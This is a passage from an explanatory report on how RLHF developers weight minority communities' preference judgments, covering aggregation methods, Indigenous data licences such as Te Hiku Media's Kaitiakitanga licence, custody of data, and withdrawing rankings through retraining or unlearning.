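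Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested separate reward models with 60 simulated raters who preferred concise, detailed or formal answers. Software sorted the data into three clusters without access to the true groups. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But each group had 20 raters, so the experiment provides little evidence about a community outnumbered 32 to one.

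Some evidence also comes from real people. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They trained separate language models on different groups' ratings. The model trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than the one trained on conservatives'. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes did. Part of that gain may come from having more training examples, since a majority vote turns several ratings into one.

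Separate reward models remove the need to weigh groups against each other in training, but someone, normally the developer, must still decide which model to use for each user. The developer could use a community's reward model for people who write in that community's language or ask for the model, but would have to guess for an English speaker who doesn't mention their background.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues for learning each person's preferences. This would put individual users in control, which doesn't help a community that wants to keep a chant private, because any user could prefer to see it. It may also be hard to do with existing data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits reward models into a part shared by all annotators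 and a part for each individual. In PRISM and a sample of Community Alignment, the individual part did not reliably improve predictions. The method did recover artificial preferences planted in the data, though it may have missed weaker real ones. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that it can pool everyone's judgments now and recover a minority's preferences later.

### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed a system that lets the builder of a classifier choose whose judgments count, and applied it to detecting toxic online comments. The system first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The builder then allocates 12 jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with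 100 different juries and takes the median result.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset implied, and they changed about 14% of the classifier's decisions. In the condolence example, a jury of 12 would tie if it had four community members, and B would win if it had five.

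Coyne classifies jury learning under the authority model, in which annotators' judgments count because of who the annotators are. But the system predicts the annotators' votes on each new case instead of collecting them, perhaps years after they did the work, and the practitioner decides how many seats their group gets. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could deliberately leave out a relevant group or put racists on the jury. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can object to it, much as lawyers can contest the removal of jurors in an American court. A community would have more authority if it allocated the seats for questions about its own customs and approved the annotators who filled them.

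### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach concentrates training on the group that the model serves worst. In Chakraborty and colleagues' version, the developer trains a reward model for each group and checks which one gives the language model's current answers the lowest score. The developer then adjusts the language model to raise that score and repeats the check. In one test with two simulated groups of equal size, GPT-4 judged the resulting model's answers better than the original's 57.5% of the time by the first group's preferences and 60% by the second's. With ordinary training on the same mix, the figures were 56% and 52%.

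Helping only the worst-off group can make the model worse for everyone else. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) therefore includes a setting, χ, that balances the two aims:

loss = (1 − χ) × weighted average of all groups' losses + χ × worst group's loss

A group's loss measures how badly the model fits its choices. At χ = 0 only the average loss matters, and at χ = 1 only the loss of the worst-served group does. Suppose the condolence pair were the whole dataset and the weights matched each group's share of it. As the developer raised χ from 0 to about 0.31, the fitted preference for A would fall from 68% to 50%. Further increases would change nothing, because any move towards B would make the other annotators the worst-served group. Training would then leave the model's odds of using the dead person's name, rather than leaving it out, unchanged. The method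 prevents a majority from completely overriding the community, but it doesn't give the community a veto.

The developer chooses χ, the weights and the list of groups. *APPA* (2026) adjusts the weights automatically during training according to how well the model has served each group so far, though someone still has to define what counts as serving a group well. On multiple-choice questions, this method improved results for the worst-off group by up to 28% over simple averaging.

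### Distributional methods

Distributional methods are meant to make a model's answers vary as people's opinions do. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about reducing immigration. If 80% of a population opposes the proposal and 20% supports it, the model should answer "No" 80% of the time and "Yes" 20% of the time.

This preserves disagreement, but a small group still has little influence. In the condolence example, including the community would lower the share of messages that use the name from 70% to 68.2%. Omitting the name at random is also a poor way to follow the community's rule, since a member's family would still receive the name in most messages.

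*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps several reward models that disagree about as often as the annotators do, and doesn't need demographic labels. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a language model to generate the views of different demographic groups and combines those views. Members of the groups supply no judgments for that step, so they have little chance to correct how the model represents them.

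A model can also present several reasonable answers, for example by offering both messages and explaining that some families avoid the name. This would help many users, but Shetty and colleagues define reasonable answers as those a majority would agree on, which could exclude a custom most people have never heard of.

### Community-specific models

A community that retrains an open model only on its own members' rankings can decide how to weight those rankings and doesn't have to outvote outsiders. It would still have to decide how much its elders' judgments count compared with young people's, or whether the families who look after a ceremony have the final say on it.

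A community may want both its own model and an agreement with the shared chatbot's developer, because that chatbot would still rely on the developer's pooled data.

### Who sets the weights

The same judgments about the condolence message can produce a clear win for either answer.

| How the developer combines the judgments | Fitted preference for A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five people per pair | 81% | 1.47 |
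| Simple pooling | 68% | 0.76 |
| Protecting the worst-off group only | 50% | 0 |
| Equal weight for each group | 40% | −0.41 |
| Weights inverse to group size | 12% | −2.01 |
| Community's judgments only | 10% | −2.20 |

The result of equal weighting depends on how the developer divides people into groups. With two groups, B wins. If the developer splits the other annotators into three groups that each prefer A with probability 0.7, the equally weighted preference for A rises to 55%, and A wins again. Whoever defines the groups can therefore decide the result without changing anyone's ranking.

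Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, separates the ability to apply a rule from the authority to choose it. Three chatbots had to recommend one option to two users who disagreed. One rule favoured the option with the highest combined rating, and another favoured the option that left the less satisfied user best off. All three chatbots could apply either rule when told to. If nobody said who should choose the rule, they went ahead and recommended an option in 93% to 98% of cases where the rules conflicted. If the users reserved that choice for themselves, the chatbots almost always asked them how to combine their preferences. The study was about recommendations, but developers can similarly ask communities about the rule before applying it in training.

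A community could negotiate a fixed weight for certain prompts, a say in which groups are listed, and a right to approve changes. It could also require the final model to agree with a certain share of rankings kept out of training, such as the 600 in the illustrative project. That would let the council check the result without following the mathematics. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) warns that matching a group's opinions doesn't prove that a model serves the group well, so the council should also read some of the model's answers.

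### Group weights and anonymity

A developer can give a community's judgments extra weight only if it knows which ones they are. Relying on self-reported membership is risky because the weights magnify mistakes. If the two groups have equal total weight, each of the community's comparisons counts about 32 times as much as anyone else's. If just 2% of the other annotators wrongly claimed membership, they would make up 39% of the people counted as members, and A would win with 52%.

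The trustee who holds the annotators' names could check membership with the community and give the developer only a yes or no for each annotator's code. Finer categories would make annotators easier to identify and the weights less reliable. Some of Chua and colleagues' demographic categories contained only one person, whose opinions would have had to represent the whole category. Researchers often drop or merge such small groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* did this to reach 13 groups, leaving out respondents who fitted none of them.

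Chakraborty and colleagues avoid labels by inferring groups from people's choices. Their software assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's comparisons, retrains the reward models on the new groups, and repeats the process. It needs a code that links each person's comparisons, but no names. These groups may be unrelated to communities, since people who like short answers could be grouped together. If the software did find a community, the developer would have identified its members without asking them, and neither they nor their council could easily correct a mistake.

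Complete anonymity also has a drawback. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per person, a developer can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split into two strongly opposed camps. Under some conditions, two comparisons linked to the same person are enough to distinguish them.

### Objections to group weights

Group weights can reinforce stereotypes if a developer treats membership as a guide to what each person thinks. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a demographic phrase in a prompt may trigger exaggerated associations, and that a label alone reveals little about the range of opinion within a group. Ali and colleagues' data support this. Agreement on toxicity among raters within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

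The risk of misrepresenting a group is greatest when a model imitates the group from its label. Weighting members' actual judgments is safer, and jury learning therefore models each annotator separately. Its interface shows how far jurors differ from others in their group. Gordon and colleagues concede that the system must still produce one decision, which can make a divided group look united.

Giving the community's judgments more weight can also make the preferences of dissenters within it less likely to prevail. One member in ten prefers the message with the name, perhaps because they no longer follow the custom. A developer can record this split and let individual members ask for the name in their own messages. The developer shouldn't give the council's official position the weight of every community member's judgment.

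In the condolence example, the objection that group weights let a community impose its norms on outsiders is convincing. If B won everywhere, people who find the name comforting would get messages without it because of a custom they don't share. The developer should limit the community's weight to messages written for its members or in its language and, when the context is unclear, let users choose.

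The restricted chant is different because disclosing it affects the community whoever is reading, so a rule that applied only to members would defeat its purpose. Giving the community's judgments more weight would also work poorly, since it would only make disclosure less likely. If the developer accepts that certain families decide who may receive the words, it should take the question out of the pool and treat their decision as a fixed rule for every user. Outsiders could not get the words, but they could still ask how to behave at the ceremony, discuss the custom and criticise it.

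## Licences, custody and later use of the data

The developer in the condolence example also has a copy of the community's 6,000 rankings. It could train next year's model on them, license them to another company or publish them, and the council might never find out. Whether the community can prevent this depends on the terms attached to the data and on custody, meaning who physically holds it. The fullest example of a community keeping control comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, though it concerns speech recordings, not human feedback.

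### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five iwi (tribes). Its paper *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) traces the organisation's work on AI to a 2013 meeting, where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that started the station's move to digital. The station later digitised thousands of hours of archived audio. Transcribing the audio by hand was slow, so the staff set out to teach a computer to do it.

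Te Hiku needed recordings matched with text. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, it first explained the project to elders and recorded them reading phrases aloud, then ran a public campaign because it needed far more speech. In ten days in 2018, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of labelled recordings. Meta took about six and a half weeks to collect the Community Alignment dataset, though comparing four answers takes much longer than reading a phrase. The campaign still shows that a community body can collect data quickly. Te Hiku had also been broadcasting to these people for 28 years, a history that a developer new to the community can't reproduce with a contract.

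Te Hiku refused corporate offers to buy the recordings, as Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) note in *IKTRACE*. According to Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) in *Power to the People?*, the concern was that if companies had the data, people with no connection to the language would build its tools and so shape its future. Māori involved in the project insisted that Māori should build any technology that came from the recordings, and that it should primarily benefit Māori.

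Te Hiku wrote these conditions into the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, and describes itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. It decides on requests for access according to tikanga (Māori custom), and any benefit has to flow back to the people the data came from. There are several versions for different tools:

- **Papa Reo API**, through which other software can use Te Hiku's speech tools. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the forbidden uses, which include surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building Māori corpora (collections of language data). Users must sign a binding agreement before they get access. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* extends guardianship to models derived from the data.
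- **Kaituhi**, a transcription service. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian, and nobody may use the service to build Māori datasets or language models.
- **Rongo**, a pronunciation app that works on the user's own phone. Te Hiku Media receives nothing unless the user chooses to share a recording. It then becomes guardian of the recording and of the scores its model gave the speaker.

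Te Hiku calls this a "living" licence that it will change as it sees fit. Te Hiku can then respond to uses nobody foresaw in 2018, but a developer might hesitate to build a product on terms that can change.

Te Hiku's first speech recogniser got about 14% of words wrong, according to a talk abstract on the University of Cambridge's website. The current one is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku has also built a synthetic voice and, since 2019, has run Papa Reo, a government-funded project. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) describes Papa Reo as a platform for smaller language communities to build their own tools while keeping their data.

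Despite the refusal, ChatGPT and Claude now write Māori fluently, after their developers scraped Māori text and audio without permission. A licence covers only material the licensor controls, and much material in Māori was already online.

Not all Māori groups want to keep large companies out. Microsoft's *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices* (2024) describes a group that was training the company's Azure tools to speak the Nāti dialect, using around 10,000 sentences and 500 spoken phrases. The group's leader saw this as a test case for other dialects. Self-determination includes the right to choose to work with a large company.

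### The Waikato voice

A smaller project raises the question of who should be guardian when only one speaker is recorded. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori text-to-speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports that Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng at the University of Waikato built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They recorded Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, for seven hours and 45 minutes, although builders of such systems usually expect to need hundreds of hours. Sixty-eight fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one and were right 65% of the time.

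Under ordinary intellectual property rules, the voice belongs to Katipa. Keegan says that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed it down and her role is to protect it for her grandchildren. For this reason, he has not released the model. He is discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and thinks they should hold it rather than the university.

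Google gave the team unconditional funding, which helped pay Katipa. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated hosting and computing power for a year. After that, somebody has to pay for these services, and iwi that accept guardianship of a model also take on its running costs.

### From speech to preference data

Some of Te Hiku's terms would suit rankings well. Suppose the community trains a reward model on its 6,000 rankings, keeps the file, and lets a developer submit answers for scoring. After 100,000 answers, the developer could train its own copy of the reward model on the scores without seeing an original ranking. The ban on building corpora through the Papa Reo API addresses this kind of copying. The extension of guardianship to derived models would also cover the reward model itself.

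Other parts of the case don't apply to rankings. Te Hiku ran its own campaign and had custody of the data from the start. Annotators usually rank answers in software run by a developer or vendor, so the company has a copy of each ranking as soon as the annotator enters it. To have the same custody as Te Hiku, a community would have to obtain the model's answers in advance and show them to annotators on its own system.

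Te Hiku could also use its recordings without anyone's help, but a community needs a developer or a model to make use of its rankings. Rankings may date quickly too, because comparisons between answers from a 2026 model may be of little use for training a 2028 model. The community therefore has a weaker bargaining position than Te Hiku, especially as a developer can look for substitutes elsewhere.

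Misuse of rankings is also harder to detect than misuse of voice recordings. A relative might recognise Katipa's voice in somebody else's product, but nobody could recognise one annotator's preference for the shorter of two emails. A community therefore has more reason to rely on custody of rankings, rather than on catching offenders.

### Instruments of control

A community can combine several legal and technical instruments, which differ in whom they bind and how they fail.

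| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive or tiered licence | People who agree to it or need its permission | The holder of the underlying rights, in court | Someone gets a copy without agreeing, or the use needs no permission |
| Provenance label | Nobody, legally | Archives, journals and developers that choose to respect it | Someone merges the data and drops the label |
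| Data trust or cooperative | Its trustees or directors; outsiders only by contract | Beneficiaries or members, against those in charge | Money runs out, or a few people take control |
| Community-run repository | Anyone who wants access | The operator, by refusing access | An approved user keeps or passes on a copy |
| Computing where the data sits | Anyone who wants to train on the data | The operator, who controls the machines | The results give away the data, or the machines cost too much |

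The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed for African datasets, sets different terms for different users. According to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, users in developing countries may use, change and share the data freely if they share it under the same licence and keep it within developing countries. Users elsewhere owe the creators royalties or other benefits. Everyone must credit contributors and respect the rights of local communities.

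Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*, argues that ordinary open licences treat a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company as equals, although only the company has the computers and staff to profit quickly. NOODL's tiers, which are based on geography, are meant to correct for this, but the creators must find out who is using the data and where. *Mafoko* (2025), a set of South African terminology under NOODL, is available on GitHub, Zenodo and Hugging Face, which serve users everywhere. A company could probably download it and ignore the terms, and the creators would have to discover the breach themselves. Tiers based on geography also fit some communities badly. A Sámi or Navajo council that wanted to favour its own members' businesses would have to write different tiers.

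The Esethu licence, described in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), has a similar structure, but its proceeds must pay for more data in the same language, collected through a local partner. Researchers and African companies can use the data for free, while companies from elsewhere are charged. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues tested the framework on isiXhosa, a South African language with about eight million native speakers, by recording eight people reading from a government magazine.

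Their financial projection is hard to believe. They project that the dataset will grow from 10 hours of speech to 893 within a year. They also assume that monthly licence income starts at 1% of the original dataset's cost and grows by 20% a quarter. At that rate, the first year's income comes to about 16% of the original cost, which would buy fewer than two more hours at the original price. The duty to reinvest is still a good idea. A preference dataset could have the same rule, with licence fees paying for new rankings or for speakers to review old ones, but a council shouldn't plan its budget around rapid growth.

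Communities could also adapt Te Hiku's terms. Taiuru has proposed five more Māori licences based on the Kaitiakitanga licence. Te Hiku doesn't let others use its licence text without approval, but it links to a guide for communities that want to write their own licence.

Local Contexts, which began in the United States, provides Traditional Knowledge and Biocultural labels. These digital tags record where material came from and how a community expects others to treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have labels on wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Three Māori tribes have applied labels to a national database of plants, fungi and microbes. One label records that a community has set consent conditions, another that it is open to commercial use, and a third that several communities have rights in the same material. Kukutai acknowledges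 that the Traditional Knowledge labels are not legally enforceable, but finds them useful to institutions that want to behave well.

Rankings would need a label on every row, because developers routinely split and mix datasets, and a label on the front page would be lost when someone extracted a subset. Even a label on every row would not carry over to the reward model, which keeps no record of which rankings produced a particular score. American copyright law restricts the removal of some identifying information, and *JIPEL Volume 12 Issue 3* (2023), an issue of a New York University law journal, includes an article by Megan Keenan on using such information to protect Indigenous cultural works. That would help only if the labelled material is under copyright.

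**Trusts and cooperatives.** In a data trust, trustees manage data or the rights in it for named beneficiaries and owe them a legal duty of loyalty. In a data cooperative, the contributors are members and vote on its policy. Either could suit Deaf signers or a scattered migrant community, because it would create a body that could negotiate, sue and hold the data. A trust keeps running when members are busy or few, while a cooperative gives them more direct control. A developer that has not signed a contract with the trust or cooperative owes it no more than it owes anyone else. Lawyers also disagree about whether data alone can be trust property.

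The Mozilla Data Collective is a platform for sharing AI datasets while their creators keep ownership and control. Tarkowski describes its approach as deliberate friction. An open licence gives everyone permission in advance, whereas a gatekeeper can ask who wants the data and why. Hugging Face also lets dataset creators register requests and monitor use. A community that uses such a platform still depends on its operator to provide access, keep the data secure and stay in business.

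Some Māori organisations also want custody of their data. RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) reports the launch of Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network designed by Te Kāhui Raraunga. Only the group that deposits data holds the keys to decrypt it, so even the operator can't read it. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre, is considering how to recover data about its land and water and host it on that land.

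Encryption protects a stored file well, but someone must decrypt the file to train on it. If the community sends the developer a readable copy, the developer can make another, and a file of 6,000 rankings with their prompts and answers might be small enough to email.

A community can avoid sending out a copy of its data by running the computation where the data is stored. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes prototypes from a Canadian training programme, including a dental care app, that run locally so that no data leaves the community's network. Keegan and Eng also chose software that can run offline.

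For rankings, the community would train the reward model on its own machine and return only scores. This need not take much hardware. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, and a machine scoring one answer a second could score an answer to each prompt in under nine hours. Current models may need far more. The developer would also have to send unreleased answers to an outside server, and its security staff may object. With enough scores, the developer could copy the reward model, so the community would need to limit how many it returns and have a contract that forbids copying.

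Someone must still decide which data may enter such a system. In late November 2026 Taiuru presented a specification for developers with 80 mandatory design requirements. The specification sorts data into three classes, according to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026). Noa data may enter an AI system, tapu data may enter only after consultation with its guardians, and rāhui data must stay offline. A council that adapted this scheme might class the boiler emails as noa, questions about how guests should behave as tapu, and anything containing the chant as rāhui. The specification is for a Māori-owned company that has chosen to adopt it, so it doesn't yet show how other developers would respond.

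### Weak support from the law

Even a community with a strong licence may have little to enforce, because copyright generally protects only works by identifiable authors, and only for a limited time. A chant that a people has passed down for 300 years has no known author and would have entered the public domain long ago, leaving anyone free to use it. Tuffery Huria, in *AI, IP, and Indigenous Rights*, contrasts this system of exclusive ownership with the Māori claim that the law should accommodate relationships between guardians and their treasures.

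Copyright protects preference data less well than recorded speech. A recording is usually under copyright. An annotator's written reason for her choice might be too, though her contract may have transferred the copyright to the vendor. The fact that she preferred A to B is probably too slight to count as a work. Countries differ on whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's answer. The whole file might be protected as a compilation, but that protection generally covers only the selection and arrangement of the contents, so others can still use the individual facts. The European Union gives a separate right to those who invest substantially in a database, which in ordinary annotation means the developer.

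The standard Creative Commons attribution licence rests on copyright, so it does not regulate uses that need no copyright permission. NOODL has a broader basis. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* says creators may also have property rights through ownership, possession or custody of a dataset. Courts may not accept such rights in a file that has already been copied. Copyright could also become weaker. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* describes pressure for exceptions that would let AI companies use protected works without paying.

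A contract can limit how a developer reuses rankings without settling who owns them, even if they have no copyright. But it normally binds only those who agree to it. Suppose the developer promises not to share the 6,000 rankings, an employee posts them online, and a second company trains on them. The council can sue the developer for breach, but it has no contract with the second company. If the rankings have no copyright, the council may have no other claim against that company unless it can show, for instance, that the company knew the material was confidential. The agreement should therefore make the developer responsible for leaks, require it to put the same terms on any contractor, and set a payment for breach in advance, since a court may find it hard to put a monetary value on the harm.

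Contracts can also work against a community. Te Hiku points out that people who upload material to Google's services give Google the right to make derivative works from it. Te Hiku built its own platforms partly for this reason.

Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Birhane and colleagues are therefore too optimistic, as far as New Zealand is concerned, when they write that existing data sovereignty laws often require communities to be key decision makers. B2B News, a business site, cites a 2024 report by the news outlet Newsroom that New Zealand law cannot protect Te Hiku's database. Te Hiku can still sue anyone who breaks a signed agreement, so the gap mainly concerns people who obtain the data without signing one. *AI future for Māori stories* (Howell, 2026) reported in May that the Ministry of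 Māori Development was leading policy work on generative AI and Māori culture, which might eventually produce stronger rights.

### The dispute over open release

Many researchers would object to much of this control. If a dataset is open, anyone can check its quality, repeat an experiment or find a use its creators missed. Outsiders could discover how inconsistent PRISM's participants were because Kirk and colleagues had released the data. A company or council that keeps its rankings private can make claims about them that outsiders can't test. Rajab and colleagues, who reject fully open licences for their own data, make the same criticism of proprietary datasets.

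Openness can also help small languages. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on African languages, shared its data and produced 46 translation benchmarks covering 39 of them. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, has a standard open licence because its creators wanted openness, though they acknowledge that such licences have shortcomings. Restricting data can prevent its use even when a community wants to share it. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) explains that the organisation's small team can't answer every request and prioritises Indigenous communities and those who support them. An earlier project in Namibia collected more than 5,000 sentences in the Oshindonga dialect with English translations, but did not release them because no suitable African licence existed.

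The main argument against an open release is that it is irreversible, whereas a council that starts with restricted access can open the data later. A licensor can't revoke the standard Creative Commons licence for people who comply with it. If the council publishes its rankings and two years later a family notices that several prompts together reveal the order of a restricted ceremony, the council can take down its own page but can't recall the copies. Removing what a model has already learned from them is a separate and harder problem.

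Critics also doubt that everyone benefits equally. Tarkowski argues that well-resourced companies can combine open local data with their own and reach the market first, so local developers find their customers already taken. Birhane and colleagues warn that this could happen to Masakhane's work. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a presentation on Te Hiku's approach, Mahelona (2022) compares putting Indigenous data into Common Voice, Mozilla's open speech collection, with taking artefacts for museums in the 18th century. The comparison fits data that others collected without asking, but it is unfair to contributors who chose to give their voices. Creative Commons reports concerns that its licences sometimes enable extractive use of African language data.

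The irreversibility of publication is a strong reason for caution, but it can't settle every case, because it would rule out publishing anything. Secrecy can also harm the community. Te Hiku warns that people sometimes guard Indigenous knowledge so closely that its own heirs can't get access to it. Te Hiku put its archive online partly because most members of its iwi live outside the Far North.

The choice should therefore depend on the data. If annotators have agreed to publication, the council could release the rankings of everyday letters, which would help researchers and reveal nothing restricted. The community should keep custody of the mourning questions and the 600 rankings reserved for testing. If developers could train on the test rankings, a good score would mean little, as supporters of open science also accept.

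Independent researchers could still check the restricted rankings by running their analysis on the community's machine and publishing the results without the data. The council and the developer might both want only friendly researchers admitted. To prevent this, the agreement could name the reviewers before anyone knows the results and let them publish unfavourable findings after speakers have checked the text for restricted knowledge.

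## Withdrawing data after training

A council with custody of its rankings can refuse new requests for them, but a developer may already have trained several models on them. Community governance treats consent as something people can take back. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that communities should keep the right to withdraw their speech data and control its later use. They warn that participation without such safeguards can become extractive. OpenCanada's essay raises the question of whether people can withdraw consent once their information has shaped an AI system, but does not answer it. For preference data, whether people can withdraw consent depends on where the rankings have ended up.

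Suppose another company buys the developer in the condolence example, and the council withdraws permission for all 6,000 rankings. By then the developer has shared the file with a research partner, pooled the rankings with 194,000 others, fitted a reward model to the combined set, and used that model to train a chatbot. It has also trained a smaller model on the chatbot's answers.

| Where the batch has gone | Can the developer remove it? | What removal takes |
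|---|---|---|
| The developer's own files | Yes, if the rows carry a label | Some staff time |
| Other people's copies | Only if they cooperate | Notices and audits |
| The reward model | Yes | Refitting it on the other 194,000 comparisons |
| The chatbot | Yes, if the developer kept the version from before preference training | Repeating that training and every later stage, then testing the result |
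| Models trained on the chatbot's answers | Sometimes, for its own models | Replacing the answers and retraining each model |

Even the first stage is easy to get wrong, because information from a deleted file can survive in other files made from it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted invented details in 50 chat histories, then deleted the original entries from an AI assistant's memory. Summaries of those entries still leaked the details, with a leakage score of 0.20 for one model. Rewriting the summaries lowered the score to 0.11, and only deleting or blanking out everything brought it to zero. For rankings, the developer would also have to check backups, test sets and any file of annotators' reasons.

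Data derived from a contribution is harder to trace when outsiders create it. The African Languages Lab's app promises contributors that they may withdraw, but Issaka and colleagues use each verified translation on the app as source material for further translations. Other contributors may therefore have already translated a sentence into other languages by the time it is withdrawn. The research partner in the example might promise to delete its copy, but as Xu and colleagues point out, a promise doesn't prove that the data is gone.

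A trained model doesn't store its training data as separate records that can be deleted. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing data from a model normally means training a new one without it, which is often prohibitively expensive. Retraining without a piece of preference data takes less computing because developers use this data late in training. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The share is probably much larger today, since developers now do far more reinforcement learning, but they still don't have to repeat the first stage of training when someone withdraws a ranking.

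The council should also consider that withdrawing its rankings could make the chatbot more likely to use the dead person's name. The message that uses the name leads by 0.76 with the rankings in the pool and by 0.85 without them. At the theoretical optimum described earlier, the chatbot would write that message about 4,800 times as often as the alternative, up from about 2,000 times. The same problem is more serious for the restricted chant. If the words are already online, the chatbot may have learned them in its first stage of training, and the annotators' rejections may help stop it from reciting them.

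Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing what the model writes, and doing one does not accomplish the other. A council that withdraws its rankings may therefore also want the developer to add a filter that stops the model from reproducing the chant. The families with custody of the chant would have to agree to this, because the filter needs some record of the words.

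### Finding the rows

All of this assumes that the developer can tell which rankings to remove. It can't if it collected them with no code for the annotator and no label for the community. The council might recognise prompts in its own language, but not its members' choices between two English emails.

Software could try to guess which rankings came from the community. If it classified 95% of rankings correctly, both the community's and everyone else's, it would find 5,700 of the community's 6,000 rankings and wrongly flag 9,700 of the other 194,000. The developer would delete more of other people's rankings than of the community's. An annotator could identify her own rankings from the reasons she wrote, but she would have to reveal who she was to everyone handling the request.

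The codes held by a trustee solve this only while the trustee keeps the list linking them to members. If the trustee destroys the list after the final payment, as good privacy practice might suggest, individual members can no longer withdraw their data. The council could still withdraw the whole batch if the data were labeled with the agreement it was collected under. The developer also needs a record of which datasets were used to train each model, or it won't know which models to retrain after deleting the data.

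### Retraining in shards

Sharded training, known as SISA, reduces the computation needed for exact removal. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs. When someone withdraws their data, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained it. This gives the same guarantee of removal as retraining every model, because the other models were never trained on that data.

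Suppose the developer trains ten reward models, each on a separate shard of 20,000 comparisons. It has to retrain only one model if all the community's rankings are in one shard, but all ten if it distributed them at random, with about 600 in each shard. Even one annotator's 100 rankings would almost certainly reach every shard. *IDSISA* (2026) similarly reports that a typical withdrawal request affected eight or nine of ten shards when data was assigned at random. Grouping data that people were likely to withdraw together reduced this to two to four shards. The agreement label would be an obvious way to group preference data.

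Smaller shards are faster to retrain but usually produce less accurate models. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), splitting a set of film reviews into 200 shards instead of five made retraining an affected shard about 56 times faster but lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 78.6%. The developer also has to train and store a model for each shard, which *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, says limits the method as models grow. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers the method rarely practical for modern language models, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it doesn't help with models that already exist.

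This approach seems more realistic for a set of small reward models than for a chatbot, although there appears to be no published test of it. The developer would still have to repeat the chatbot's reinforcement learning, because the chatbot learned from the reward models' combined scores.

### Approximate unlearning

Instead of retraining, a developer can adjust the finished model to weaken the effect of particular data. Researchers have tried this on preference data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, reversed the training of a reward model on selected comparisons:

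θ_new = θ_old − α∇L(selected comparisons)

Here θ stands for the reward model's internal settings, α for the size of each step, and L for the log-likelihood of the annotators' choices. ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest. Ordinary training moves θ in that direction, which makes those choices more probable, and unlearning moves θ in the opposite direction.

It is hard to know when to stop. In the condolence example, each step makes the community's choices less probable and so increases the lead of the message with the name. The developer should stop when the lead has risen from 0.76 to 0.85, the value for a reward model trained without the batch, but the formula does not show when that happens. If the developer continues past that point, the reward model will favour the message with the name more strongly than if the community had never taken part.

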